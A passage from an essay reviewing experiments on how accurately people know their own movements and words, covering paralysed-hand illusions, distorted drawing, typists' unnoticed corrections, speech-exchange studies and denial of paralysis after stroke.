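6. Her brain compares these signals with the ones the forward model predicted. It dampens the part that matches. A mismatch suggests that something outside has interfered, or that the forward model needs correcting.

The comparison in step 4 takes place before any feedback arrives. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out in *So you think you can dance?* that this lets people move fluently despite the delay in their senses.

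Once feedback arrives, the brain can combine it with the prediction to estimate where the hand is. The usual statistical method weights each source by its reliability, measured as one divided by its variance (the average squared error). Suppose, for illustration, that the forward model puts the hand at 0 degrees with a variance of 4, while vision puts it at 8 degrees with a variance of 12.

estimate = (0/4 + 8/12) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 2 degrees

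The prediction gets three quarters of the weight and vision gets one quarter. If the two sources make independent errors and neither is consistently off to one side, the combined estimate has a variance of 3, which is lower than the variance of either source alone. If the hand really is at 8 degrees, the estimate is badly wrong.

The estimate of 2 degrees also doesn't show how much the prediction and the visual reading differed. A prediction of 1 degree and a visual reading of 5 would have given the same estimate. A person can notice the conflict only if the brain compares the two sources separately and the person becomes aware of the result.

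### A paralysed hand that seems to move

If commands contribute to the estimate, someone with no feedback should feel her hand move when she tries to move it. Gandevia, Smith and colleagues tested this in *Motor commands can produce sensations of displacement of the hand* (2006), with six volunteers who didn't know its purpose. A frame held the right hand at various angles, and the volunteers set a pointer with the left hand to show where they felt the right wrist to be. They did this while relaxed and while pushing against the frame at 30 per cent of their maximum strength. The experimenters then inflated a cuff on the upper arm to cut off the blood supply until the hand was paralysed and numb except to a painful pinch, and repeated the test.

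| Effort | Average shift in felt position with normal feeling | Average shift when paralysed and numb |
|---|---|---|
| Bending the wrist (flexion) | 2.4 degrees | 21.1 degrees |
| Straightening it (extension) | 5.4 degrees | 30.5 degrees |

The shifts were always in the direction of the effort. They were large but varied widely between people, with standard deviations of about 13 degrees in the paralysed condition. A rough calculation, which assumes the commands had the same influence in both conditions, suggests that normal feedback removed some 80 to 90 per cent of that influence. Researchers could therefore easily have missed the effect in people with normal sensation.

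The volunteers may only have inferred that the wrist had bent, because they knew they were trying to bend it, and set the pointer to match. A later experiment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Phantom hands*, Walsh, Gandevia and Taylor report that people whose hand was paralysed, numb and hidden under a towel felt it moving continuously as they tried to push with it. The hand seemed to move further when they tried for longer, and both further and faster when they tried harder. They knew the hand was paralysed, so if they had been inferring its movement from what they knew, they should have concluded that it was still.

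In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010) blocked nerve signals to and from a limb and stimulated two motor areas of the brain with magnetic pulses. The participants felt movement although the limb was still. They were not trying to move, so they could not have inferred the movement from an intention. However, a feeling of movement should not be treated as a feeling of acting, since Penfield's patients disowned the movements he produced in them.

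Earlier studies had found no sign of the effect at the elbow, so *The contribution of motor commands to position sense* compares the elbow with the wrist. Each experiment had 20 participants, and the researchers used the same two methods at both joints. According to the published abstract, both methods produced illusions at the wrist, but neither did at the elbow. Motor commands may therefore contribute more to position sense at some joints than at others.

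The choice of test also matters. In a common one, researchers move a blindfolded person's arm to an angle and later ask her to reproduce it. Weber, Panzirsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Human limb position sense measured by repositioning during changes of gravity* that this test had shown little sign of relying on muscle spindles, the stretch sensors usually thought to provide the sense of position. They repeated the test on aircraft flights that change the pull of gravity, because such changes disturb the spindles. If tests of position sense draw on different signals, no single test can show how much commands contribute.

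Older studies had also pointed the other way. Ross cites reports that people completely paralysed by curare know they aren't moving, and a survey of 300 amputees in which phantom limbs seemed to move only when muscles in the stump contracted. Curare leaves the sensory nerves working, which may explain the first result. But Jenkinson and Fotopoulou cite work which found that motor commands bias where people feel a limb to be, even when the limb's sensors still work. Walsh and colleagues mention that someone who has lost an arm at the shoulder may still make phantom finger movements, despite having none of the finger muscles left. On balance, this evidence favours Wundt's mixed view over James's.

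### A patient who corrected her movements without noticing

In 2002 Pierre Fourneret and colleagues studied a woman who had lost touch and proprioception. She drew with her hand hidden while a display distorted the direction of the line she saw. She corrected for the distortion, so her hand moved at an angle while the line on the screen looked right, but she reported no conflict. Healthy people also overlook modest distortions in this task.

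This is hard to reconcile with the view that people feel their commands. The woman had no sensation from her hand, so her commands were the only internal evidence that it was going the wrong way. If a command can make a paralysed hand feel bent by 20 or 30 degrees, we might expect hers to have given her some sense of the error.

I think the two results are compatible, because the participants had different information. Gandevia's volunteers had almost nothing but the command to go on, so it could determine where the hand seemed to be. The patient was watching a line that looked right, and she had long depended on her eyes to guide her movements. In the estimation example, this would mean giving vision most of the weight. The questions also differed. Gandevia and colleagues asked where the hand was, which a combined estimate can answer, while the patient had to notice a conflict, which requires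 access to the separate sources.

Her forward model may also have adapted. As she corrected her drawing, the model could have learned that a command aimed to one side now produced a straight line on the screen. Its prediction would then have matched what she saw, leaving no conflict to notice. If so, her case shows that the commands behind predictions are unconscious, but not that the predictions themselves are. The evidence also comes from only one patient, and she may have noticed something odd without describing it as a conflict.

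An experiment on healthy people in Abdulkarim and Ehrsson's *Recalibration of hand position sense during unconscious active and passive movement* (2017) supports this reading. Participants watched live video of their own hidden right hand. An illusion led them to move the hand 8 centimetres to the side of its image without knowing it. In another condition, a machine moved the hand to the same place too slowly for them to notice. If participants were aware of their own motor commands, they should have located the hand more accurately after moving it themselves. But they placed it closer to the image, and so further from its true position, than they did after the machine had moved it.

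When people notice a distortion, they probably rely partly on feedback from the limb (proprioception). In *Proprioception contributes to the sense of agency during visual observation*, Balslev, Cole and Miall (2007) use people's judgements of timing to argue that proprioception helps them recognise their own hand movements when they see them. Fourneret's patient had lost this feedback.

### Are people aware of the predicted movement?

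Blakemore and colleagues propose that people are normally aware of their goal and of the movement the forward model predicts. On their view, people aren't aware of the commands or of the small corrections made along the way, and have only limited awareness of the actual movement unless it departs from the prediction. This view partly supports both sides of the nineteenth-century dispute, since it agrees with James that people are aware of expected sensations rather than of the command, and with Helmholtz that the command affects what they are aware of.

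In Benjamin Libet's experiments, people judged that they had started moving about 80 milliseconds before the movement began, so their awareness can't have depended on feedback from it. But that awareness could have come from the intention or the command just as well as from a prediction. In a study by Castiello and colleagues, a target jumped while people were reaching for it, and their hands began to correct for the jump more than 200 milliseconds before they became aware of it. This shows that corrections can happen without awareness, though the study provides little evidence about what people were aware of instead.

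A further argument comes from the tickling experiments, in which people moved a robotic arm with the left hand and a second arm drew a piece of foam across the right palm after a delay of 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The touch tickled more as the delay increased, but no participant noticed the delay. So a mismatch between prediction and feedback can change a sensation without the person noticing the mismatch. But participants were rating the actual touch on the palm, so they were aware of the actual result.

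The hidden-hand drawing tasks, which Blakemore and colleagues also cite, raise a difficulty for their proposal. If a person corrects by steering left, her forward model receives a copy of that command and should predict that her hand will go left. Someone aware of this prediction ought to say that her hand went left, but people generally say that it went straight. They seem to be reporting what they intended or what they saw. Blakemore and colleagues could answer that the relevant prediction is about the line on the screen, which does go straight. That may be right, but then people aren't aware of the predicted movement of the hand, and the experiments can't distinguish awareness of a prediction from awareness of a goal. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou trace awareness sometimes to predictions and sometimes to intentions, including when they explain why some stroke patients deny that they are paralysed.

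The experiments with paralysed hands better distinguish between a prediction computed from the motor command and a memory of a goal. Volunteers were asked to make a certain effort, and the distance and speed of the movement they felt varied with the effort's strength and duration. That looks more like a prediction than a memory.

Some people with schizophrenia say that an outside force is making their movements, even when the movements match what they intended, which is another reason to think that a goal isn't enough. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that these patients know their goal and know that they have moved, but don't feel that they started the movement because they lack awareness of the predicted movement. They cite studies in which such patients were poor at rapid corrections that depend on prediction but corrected normally when they could see their hands. The studies also found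 that touching themselves felt as intense to these patients as being touched. These results fit the proposal, but they show that the patients' prediction is faulty and only suggest that they lack awareness of it.

### Does awareness of a prediction count as direct access?

Awareness of a prediction is direct in the causal sense, because the information comes from the command by an internal route. But it is awareness of the movement the command should produce, and the prediction would be the same if the movement failed. The volunteers' reports about their paralysed hands were grounded in their commands, since they felt a larger movement when they made a stronger effort, even though their hands did not move.

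The answer is less clear in the stronger sense, which excludes inference, because a forward model does something very like inference. It predicts the result of a command from what such commands have done in the past, much as Paul's typist reasons from her intention. But the person doesn't draw this conclusion herself and can't withdraw it. Amputees know that the arm is gone and still feel it move, whereas someone who inferred that her arm was moving would stop believing it once she remembered that she had no arm. In this respect, awareness of a prediction is more like seeing an optical illusion than like reasoning, so a philosopher who denies that agents infer their actions could accept that they have such awareness.

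It would also improve on Paul's inference, because a prediction computed from the command could reveal a wrong command, such as the typist's "there" for "their", but could not reveal that a finger had missed its key.

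## How accurately do people know the movements and words they have just produced?

To test whether people report what they did or only what they intended, experimenters must secretly make a person's movement differ from what the person intended, or from what the person sees and hears of it.

In 1963, the Danish psychologist Torsten Nielsen used a mirror to give people false visual feedback about their hand movements. Participants drew a straight line with a gloved hand inside a box. On some trials, the mirror showed them the experimenter's hand instead, in an identical glove. When that hand veered off the line, participants steered their own hand the other way to compensate. They took the hand they saw for their own, even though it wasn't moving where they wanted.

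In Fourneret and Jeannerod's *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (1998), thirteen people drew lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed them the line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer turned the line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. If it turned the line 10 degrees to the right, a participant had to move her hand about 10 degrees to the left to keep the line looking straight.

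Participants consistently made this correction. After each trial, they chose from 13 lines printed on a card to show which way their hand had gone (Oancea, 2024, *Measuring Conscious Monitoring and Metacognition of Motor Performance*). They grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 people put its movement on the wrong side. In case the card was the problem, participants in a second session closed their eyes and drew the direction they thought their hand had taken. They did poorly at that too.

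If people relied on a weighted average of what they saw and what they felt, that would explain some underestimation. But an average of straight ahead and 10 degrees to the left can't fall on the right, so the nine people who chose the wrong side must have used something else. Perhaps they remembered the line starting to drift to the right before they corrected it.

Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that healthy people aren't aware of signals generated by their own movements. That seems too strong, since four participants did get the side right, and 10 degrees is a small angle. People do notice larger conflicts. Serrien and Spapé (2011), in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, had participants follow a target while the display rotated their movements by 0, 20 or 60 degrees. Participants noticed the 60-degree rotation but didn't distinguish 20 degrees from none,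 even though the 20-degree rotation made their tracking less accurate and changed its direction.

### Correcting first and noticing later

Castiello and colleagues (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, measured how long people take to notice a change that their hand is already responding to. Participants reached for an object that sometimes moved just as their hand set off. They had to adjust their reach and call out "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the change. The first sign of a correction was that the hand's acceleration peaked after 107 milliseconds when the object moved, compared with 120 milliseconds when it stayed still. Participants called out 420 milliseconds after the object moved, more than 300 milliseconds after this first sign.

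Reaching at the same time did not slow the call, since participants who called out without reaching took just as long. Those who reached without calling out also corrected at the same speed. A more serious problem is that the 420 milliseconds include the time it takes to produce a syllable. Participants must have noticed the change somewhat before they made a sound, so the delay in awareness is shorter than the figures suggest. How much shorter is unclear, because the experiment can't separate the time taken to notice from the time taken to speak.

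In some other experiments, people never notice the change. Sarrazin, Cleeremans and Haggard (2007), in *How do we know what we are doing*, describe a study in which the target moved during a rapid eye movement, when people are nearly blind to such changes. Participants still pointed to the new position.

These experiments show that people can be slow to notice a change in the target, but not what people know about their own movement. Johnson, van Beers and Haggard, whose work Sarrazin and colleagues review, addressed this in 2002 by asking participants to repeat the path their hand had just taken. When participants had followed a jumping target, their repeated path curved later and less than the original. In another condition, they had to move in the opposite direction whenever the target jumped, which is hard to do quickly. Their repeated movement then turned faster and more strongly than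 the original, and was closer to what they should have done than to what they had done.

Sarrazin and colleagues then tested whether expectations have the same effect. Seven volunteers pointed at a light that jumped 12 centimetres to the right on half the trials, 25 milliseconds after the hand left its starting button. Before each movement they rated how strongly they expected a jump, and afterwards they repeated the path. When they had strongly expected the jump, they were more likely to exaggerate their turn towards the new position. They understated the turn more when there was a six-second delay between the rating and the movement, or between the movement and its repetition. The researchers conclude that awareness of an action mixes what the person intended with what the body did, and that the influence of the intention fades within seconds.

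The sample was small, at seven people, and repeating a movement introduces its own errors. A participant who expected the jump may have repeated her plan without believing that her hand had followed it. Still, random copying errors wouldn't depend on what she had expected.

### Did participants lack the information or hold back from reporting it?

Someone who fails to report a deviation may have no information about it, or too little to be willing to report it. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. It assumes that each trial gives a person some amount of evidence that something went wrong, and that she says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a threshold, called her criterion.

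The theory describes her with two numbers. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence on trials with a deviation and on trials without one, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. If the evidence varies normally, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x, then:

correct "yes" answers = Φ(d′/2 − c)

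false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) measured sensitivity and criterion in 31 people who used a joystick to move a cursor straight to a target while lying in a brain scanner. The computer deflected the cursor on 79 per cent of trials. After each trial, participants said whether this had happened and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their sensitivity averaged 1.60. Their criterion averaged 0.33, which means they were somewhat reluctant to say "yes".

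| Participant | d′ | c | Says "yes" when there was a deviation | Says "yes" when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant, like the average participant | 1.60 | 0.33 | 68% | 13% |
| Neutral | 1.60 | 0 | 79% | 21% |
| Quick to say "yes" | 1.60 | −0.33 | 87% | 32% |
| Has no information | 0 | 0.33 | 37% | 37% |

The first three people have the same information, but the first misses 32 per cent of deviations and the third misses 13 per cent. Only the last person really lacks access. (Pereira's participants actually said "yes" on 67 per cent of trials with a deviation and 17 per cent of those without. The small difference from the first row arises because the paper averages d′ and c across people.)

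The confidence ratings suggest that people still had some information about the deviation when they said "no". The further the cursor strayed on those trials, the less confident they were in their answer, whereas a person with no information would have been equally confident whatever the size of the deviation. Pereira and colleagues also calculated how much of the information behind people's answers was available for their confidence ratings. On a scale where 1 means all of it, the result was 0.96 for "no" answers and 0.99 for "yes" answers. In the brain scans, activity in a wide network, including the front of the prefrontal cortex, rose with the size of the cursor error after accounting for the answer people gave. Pereira and colleagues take these results to challenge the idea of "limited monitoring" in the title of Fourneret and Jeannerod's paper.

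They do show that some unreported deviations leave a trace that people can use. But participants could see the cursor throughout, so a lower confidence rating may only mean that they had seen it stray from the straight path. Pereira and colleagues tested this by calculating how well someone would do by using only the cursor's greatest distance from that path. With the same rate of false alarms as the participants, such a person would detect 42 per cent of deviations, whereas participants detected 67 per cent. Pereira and colleagues infer that people used something besides what they saw. They could have compared the cursor with how their hand was moving, for example. But the cursor took two seconds to trace its path, and participants might also have noticed the deviation from the path's shape or timing. The result therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that people had an internal source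 of information.

Participants in the two experiments also had to report different things. Pereira's had to say whether the cursor had gone astray, and Fourneret and Jeannerod's had to say where their hand had gone. A person can sense that the cursor strayed without knowing how her hand moved to correct it.

Experimenters can avoid the problem of a strict criterion by showing people two paths and making them choose which one was theirs, since nobody can then answer "I noticed nothing". Arbuzova and colleagues did this in 2021 with participants who threw a virtual ball at a target. According to Oancea, participants were more confident when they had chosen correctly. In Oancea's own study, a master's thesis, fifty people reached for a target on a screen and then saw their actual path beside an altered one. They chose correctly less often than she had expected, and did worst when the alteration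 came at the start of the reach, but they too were more confident when they were right.

Her results partly support both sides. People had a sense of how well they were judging, as the confidence studies suggest, but they were poor at recognising their own movements even when they had to choose. So a strict criterion can't explain everything that people fail to report, and some of the information must be missing or too weak to use. Or people may know how their arm moved but have trouble recognising that movement as a line on a screen.

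### Typists and the computer's corrections

In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump directly compared skilled typists' reports of their errors with their control of their typing. As the typists typed words, a computer occasionally changed the display, either inserting an error into a word they had typed correctly or silently correcting an error they had made. The researchers asked the typists about their errors and measured their typing speed, because people usually slow down briefly after hitting a wrong key.

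| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What the typist tended to claim | Typing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | Typed it correctly | Normal speed |
| Error | Error | Made an error | Slower |
| Correct word | Error inserted by the computer | Made an error | Normal speed |
| Error | Word corrected by the computer | Typed it correctly | Slower |

The typists' claims about their typing matched what appeared on the screen, but their typing speed depended on the keys they had actually pressed. In Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, Logan suggests that errors are detected at two levels, with a lower system that does the typing and registers its slips, and a higher one that assigns credit and blame.

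The typing results are stronger evidence of a gap between control and report than the drawing experiments are. Someone drawing with a hidden hand can correct the line by watching it, without using information about where the hand is. The typists couldn't have learned of their error from the screen, because it showed the right word, so the information that slowed them must have come from the keystroke.

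The slowing needn't have come from the motor command, though. A finger that lands on the wrong key feels slightly different, so the slowing could depend on touch and proprioception, which are indirect in the causal sense. It may not involve detecting an error at all, since a finger in the wrong place takes longer to get back. So the experiment doesn't show that typists have direct access to their commands. It does count against Blakemore and colleagues' proposal that people's reports normally follow a movement predicted from the command. When the command itself was wrong, such a prediction should have made the typists doubt the correct word on the screen.

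The typists' mistake was also reasonable. A screen normally shows what someone has typed, and few people in 2010 had reason to suspect that a computer was secretly correcting their typing. Some typists may also have thought that a question about errors referred to the finished word rather than their keystrokes.

Skilled typists also have trouble reporting where keys are in relation to each other, even though they type well. In *Do you know where your fingers have been* (2010), participants judged the direction from one letter to another on a keyboard. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or who typed the two letters before answering. Typing the letters apparently gave them information about the layout that they couldn't easily get by thinking about it.

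### A different word in the speaker's own voice

People can check what they have said by hearing it through the air and through the bones of the skull, by feeling the position of their tongue and lips, and by feeling surfaces in the mouth touch (Lind and Hartsuiker, 2020, *Self-Monitoring in Speech Production*). They also react to small changes in the sound of their own voice. *Speech-induced suppression and vocal feedback sensitivity in human cortex* describes how speakers lower their pitch when an experimenter raises the pitch of the voice they hear in their headphones. *Reality Monitoring and Feedback Control of Speech Production Are Related Through Self-Agency* holds that speakers feel they produced a sound only when it closely matches what they expected to hear. If that is right, a completely different word should seem to come from someone else.

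Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real‐Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested how accurately 78 Swedish speakers knew what they had just said. Participants did a Stroop task, naming the colour in which colour words were printed. If the word "green" appeared in grey, the right answer was "grey". They wore headphones that blocked most outside sound and played their own voice back to them, somewhat louder than usual. The experimenter secretly recorded them saying "grey" (*grå*) and "green" (*grön*), which sound alike in Swedish. On four of the 250 trials, when a participant said one of these words, the computer blocked it and played the recording of her saying the other, so she gave the right answer but heard herself give the wrong one. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. Experimenters now test language models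 in a similar way, by inserting text into a model's turn.

An exchange worked best if the recorded word began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken one. Participants detected 32 per cent of the exchanges with this timing, and the researchers classed very few of these detections as certain. The researchers counted vague confusion as a detection, as well as cases where a participant said she had noticed something odd only after they revealed the trick. With worse timing, participants detected about 56 per cent, a figure calculated from the published counts.

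That left 91 undetected exchanges across both kinds of timing. Lind and colleagues sorted them by what participants answered and what they said in a final interview.

| What the participant did | Number of exchanges |
|---|---|
| Said that she had spoken the inserted word | 35 |
| Corrected herself aloud, for example "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Gave the word she had really said, but later described this as a correction | 27 |
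| Gave the word she had really said, and it was unclear what she believed | 14 |

Lind and colleagues count the first three rows as accepted, which makes 77 of the 91 cases, or 85 per cent. That figure depends partly on the interviews, because in the 27 cases in the third row the participant gave the right word at the time, and the evidence that she believed she had said the wrong one comes from what she remembered afterwards. The first two rows alone make up 55 per cent, which is still a high rate of accepting words they hadn't said, given that participants reported their own words correctly 99.4 per cent of the time on ordinary trials.

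Lind and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, arguing that speakers often have no detailed idea of what they are going to say and partly work out their meaning by listening to themselves. But a participant who corrects herself with "I mean grey" knows which word she meant and is wrong only about which word she said. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that people judge their words partly by listening to them, but little evidence that they learn their intentions that way. Naming colours may also be a poor test of the bolder claim, because the task fixes the right answer in advance, whereas in conversation people often start a sentence without knowing how it will end.

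### The dispute over the detection rate

Meekings, Boebinger and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Know What We're Saying*, raised three objections to Lind's experiment. They recalculated the detection rate without Lind's exclusions and got 73 per cent. They pointed out that people hear their own voice mainly through bone, which playing a recording through headphones doesn't reproduce. They also argued that the Stroop task places unusual demands on attention, so people might notice an exchange more easily in ordinary speech. A later review, *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, repeats the 73 per cent figure and the concern about the task's mental demands. It concludes that the experiment doesn't refute theories in which speakers catch errors by comparing what they hear with what they planned.

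Lind and colleagues excluded 129 exchanges because they came after a participant's first detection. In *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015), Lind, Hall and colleagues defend this by arguing that anyone who has caught one exchange will start looking for others, whereas they wanted to know how people monitor themselves when they suspect nothing. They add that counting only each participant's first exchange, which requires no exclusions, gives a detection rate of 38 per cent, even though half of those exchanges were badly timed.

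Judging by the published counts, the 73 per cent seems to include every exchange that participants didn't clearly accept. They clearly accepted 77 of the 284 usable exchanges, which leaves 207, or 73 per cent. Those 207 include the 129 exchanges that Lind left out and the 14 unclear cases, so if Meekings and colleagues calculated their figure this way, it is not the proportion that participants detected. For unsuspecting speakers, 38 per cent is the better estimate of the detection rate.

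But the same counts also partly support the critics. Because Lind and colleagues dropped every exchange after a participant's first detection, the 64 detections in their analysis must have come from 64 different people. So although speakers usually miss a single false word, about four in five of the 78 participants noticed something at least once in four exchanges, even if some mentioned it only after hearing about the trick.

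On the second objection, Lind and colleagues reply that a more realistic voice would have fooled even more people. This is persuasive about sound, because hearing the true word through bone could only have helped participants catch the exchange. Researchers can now mask some of the sound conducted through bone. In *Articulatory effort modulates speech adaptation to auditory perturbations* (2026), they did this by mixing noise into the headphones while altering a vowel to make the French word *noeud* ("knot") sound more like *nez* ("nose"). Using such masking in a word exchange would show how much participants had relied on hearing the true word through bone.

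Their reply to the third objection is that the Stroop task makes self-monitoring unusually easy. Participants were paying close attention to their answers, could remember the colour they had just seen, and had nearly always been right before. Meekings and colleagues could answer that the task also makes a slip believable, because reading out the printed word is the mistake people expect to make. Both points seem right, but the first suggests that people would accept a false word more often in ordinary conversation, while the second suggests they would do so less often. Only a test with ordinary conversation could settle how often they would accept one.

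### What control processes register and reports leave out

The typing experiment gives the clearest evidence that the processes controlling an action can have information about its output that is missing from the person's verbal report. Typists slowed down after errors that they then denied making. The drawing experiments give weaker evidence for this, since participants kept steering to one side while reporting that they had gone straight, or even to the other side. In the speech experiment, Lind and colleagues studied only speakers' reports and didn't measure whether they adjusted anything after an exchange.

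People's reports may miss information about their actions for several reasons. Pereira's participants apparently had some of this information but needed strong evidence before mentioning it. Participants in the drawing experiments may have merged the directions they felt and saw into one impression. The typists may have noticed a slip and then dismissed it when they saw the right word. Sarrazin's volunteers described their movements differently after six seconds, so some information may have been lost from memory. An experimenter who asks only "What did you do?" can't distinguish between these explanations. Confidence ratings and forced choices help reveal information that people are reluctant to mention, and asking sooner helps limit forgetting.

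These experiments do not show that people lack internal access to what they do. Each gave participants misleading evidence, so the results show which source people believed when two sources disagreed. A typist working with the screen off might report her slips quite well. The volunteers with paralysed hands had almost no feedback, yet they felt movements that depended on their commands.

The false outputs that people accept as their own are mostly ones they could plausibly have produced, so someone relying on their reports would have no reason to doubt them either. Participants noticed a 60-degree rotation, and they caught false words more often when these were badly timed. Lind and colleagues expect that a speaker who named a picture of a cat and heard herself say "mat" would reject the word, because it makes no sense as an answer.

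## Can someone be wrong about whether they acted at all?

The typists, the speakers and the people drawing with a hidden hand had all acted, and were wrong only about what they had done. Other people believe they have moved when they haven't, or move and don't recognise the movement as their own.

### Paralysed patients who say they are moving

A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left side of the body (hemiplegia). Some patients don't acknowledge the paralysis, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) report in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* that about 32 per cent of patients with right-hemisphere damage have it at the very start, 18 per cent within the first week and 5 per cent at six months.

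*Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem* (Blakeslee, 2005) describes a patient of the neuroscientist Anna Berti whose left arm lay motionless in her lap. Berti asked whether she could raise it, and then whether she was raising it, and she said yes both times. *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness* (Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu, 2010) mentions a patient who tried to clap with only the right hand and insisted, "Yes, I am clapping." Jenkinson and Fotopoulou mention another patient, who said that she could get up to greet her visitors but that her doctor wanted her to rest. She was wrong about what she could do, but she didn't claim to be doing it. Some patients deny the paralysis but stay in bed, and others admit it but try to walk. So a patient with this diagnosis needn't have a false belief about any particular action.

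Doctors long took the denial for a psychological defence against terrible news. In *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005) looked for a neurological cause by comparing the brain damage of 30 patients whose left sides were paralysed. Twelve had only neglect, meaning they ignored the left side of space, 17 had both neglect and denial, and one had only denial. Denial was associated with damage to areas that plan and carry out movements, especially the premotor cortex, and to the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and joints. Berti told Blakeslee that the supplementary motor area, which is involved in imagining movements, was working almost normally in these patients.

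Berti and colleagues suggest that the brain monitors a movement with the same network that produces it. That would explain why one stroke can take away both the movement and the knowledge that it is missing. But only one patient had denial without neglect, so the study mostly compares two groups of patients with neglect. Also, damage to an area doesn't show what the area used to do.

### Does the intention to move produce the false belief?

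Most explanations assume that the brain normally compares expected movement with actual movement, but they differ on what has gone wrong. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review three of them in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. Kenneth Heilman thinks that the patients no longer form an intention to move the arm, so they expect no movement and aren't surprised when the arm stays still. Chris Frith and his colleagues think that the patients do intend and predict the movement, but that sensory loss or neglect keeps them from finding out that it didn't happen. Berti thinks that this information arrives, but that the stroke has damaged the mechanism that compares it with the prediction.

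Heilman's account explains why a patient might overlook the paralysis, but not why she would say that she is raising her arm. The evidence that these patients lack intentions is also thin. In one study, a patient with denial tried to squeeze a device with his weak hand, and his chest muscles didn't contract, although other patients' did. But he could apparently squeeze it a little, so he may not have been fully paralysed. When Berti and her colleagues asked another patient to reach with a paralysed arm, muscles at the back of the neck on that side tensed, as they do in healthy people.

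Two further studies suggest that patients can still plan the movement. Jenkinson and two colleagues showed people a handle at various angles and asked which end their thumb would touch if they grasped it with the left hand. They checked the answers against how patients grasped the handle with the good hand, since the two hands mirror each other. Eight patients with denial got about 80 per cent right, as did ten paralysed patients without it. In *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues (2013) found that, in two patients with denial, the movement intended with the paralysed hand distorted what the healthy hand was drawing.

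None of this shows that the intention causes the false belief. In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) tested whether it does by varying the intention while keeping what the patient saw the same. They studied eight paralysed patients, four of whom denied their paralysis, and replaced each patient's left hand with a lifelike rubber one that the patients took for their own. In the key trials, the rubber hand stayed still, and the experimenters asked, "Did your left hand move?"

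| What the patient expected | Patients with denial | Patients without denial |
|---|---|---|
| To move the hand herself | Often said it had moved | Said it had stayed still |
| That the experimenter would move it | Said it had stayed still | Said it had stayed still |
| No movement | Said it had stayed still | Said it had stayed still |

The patients with denial could evidently see that the hand was still, because they said so whenever they hadn't meant to move it. So neglect can't explain their mistake. A general failure to notice unexpected outcomes can't explain it either, since they admitted that the hand had stayed still when they had expected someone else to move it. With only four patients in each group, the result could depend on a few unusual people. The patients also answered only yes or no, so we can't tell whether a patient felt her hand move or concluded that it must have moved.

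Loss of feeling in the arm doesn't explain the mistake either, because patients can have one without the other. Carota and colleagues describe a woman, GL, who had no sensation from her limbs. She knew that she was bending her finger but couldn't tell whether it was moving as she expected. Sensory loss might therefore make it easier to believe in a movement that isn't happening, but someone who has lost only sensation can still check by looking.

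A harder problem for the intention-based explanation is that trying to move sometimes makes patients aware of their paralysis. Surgeons planning operations for epilepsy can put half the brain to sleep with a barbiturate, which causes temporary paralysis and sometimes denial of it. In one study of four such patients, three became more aware of the paralysis after trying to move the arm, and the fourth did after trying and seeing that it stayed still. Another patient, a man of 27 who had denied his paralysis for more than a year after a head injury, strained to lift his arm and said, "oh, dear me, it's not moving". If the intention alone produced the belief, these attempts should have convinced the patients that they had moved. They must still have been able to compare the attempt with the result, at least for a moment, so an intention probably misleads a patient only when that comparison fails.

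### Why patients don't learn from their failures

An intention may explain why a patient thinks she is raising her arm, but not why she still thinks she can walk after falling out of bed. Pacella and colleagues compared brain scans of 95 paralysed patients who denied their paralysis with those of 79 who didn't. Denial was associated with damage to three brain networks or to the connections within them. One is involved in monitoring movements, another in emotion, memory and thinking about oneself, and the third in noticing what is important. Damage to only one of the three didn't explain the condition. Pacella and colleagues conclude that patients have trouble both monitoring their movements and updating what they believe about themselves, so beliefs from before the stroke persist.

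This study is much larger than the others, but it included only right-hemisphere strokes and inferred what the patients couldn't do from where the damage was. Some behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. Patients who said they could walk normally have admitted that someone else in their condition couldn't. Another patient lost her denial suddenly and permanently when she watched a video of herself failing to move her arm. She later explained that she had kept hoping she could move. She was no longer trying to move while she watched, which may have helped, but she could also see herself as an onlooker would.

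The two explanations fit together well, because the intention accounts for what the patient believes during the attempt and the failure to update accounts for what she goes on believing afterwards. They also fit Paul's view that people infer their actions from their intentions, since a patient can only infer that she is raising her arm if she believes the arm works. A patient who intends to raise her arm, and still believes after the stroke that it works, would conclude that she is raising it.

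### Producing both errors with an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of an awake patient to find areas that they should avoid cutting. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, used this to produce both kinds of mistake in seven patients. By the count in The Psychologist, they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in three patients and the premotor cortex, nearer the front, in four. (Christensen and colleagues count four parietal patients.)

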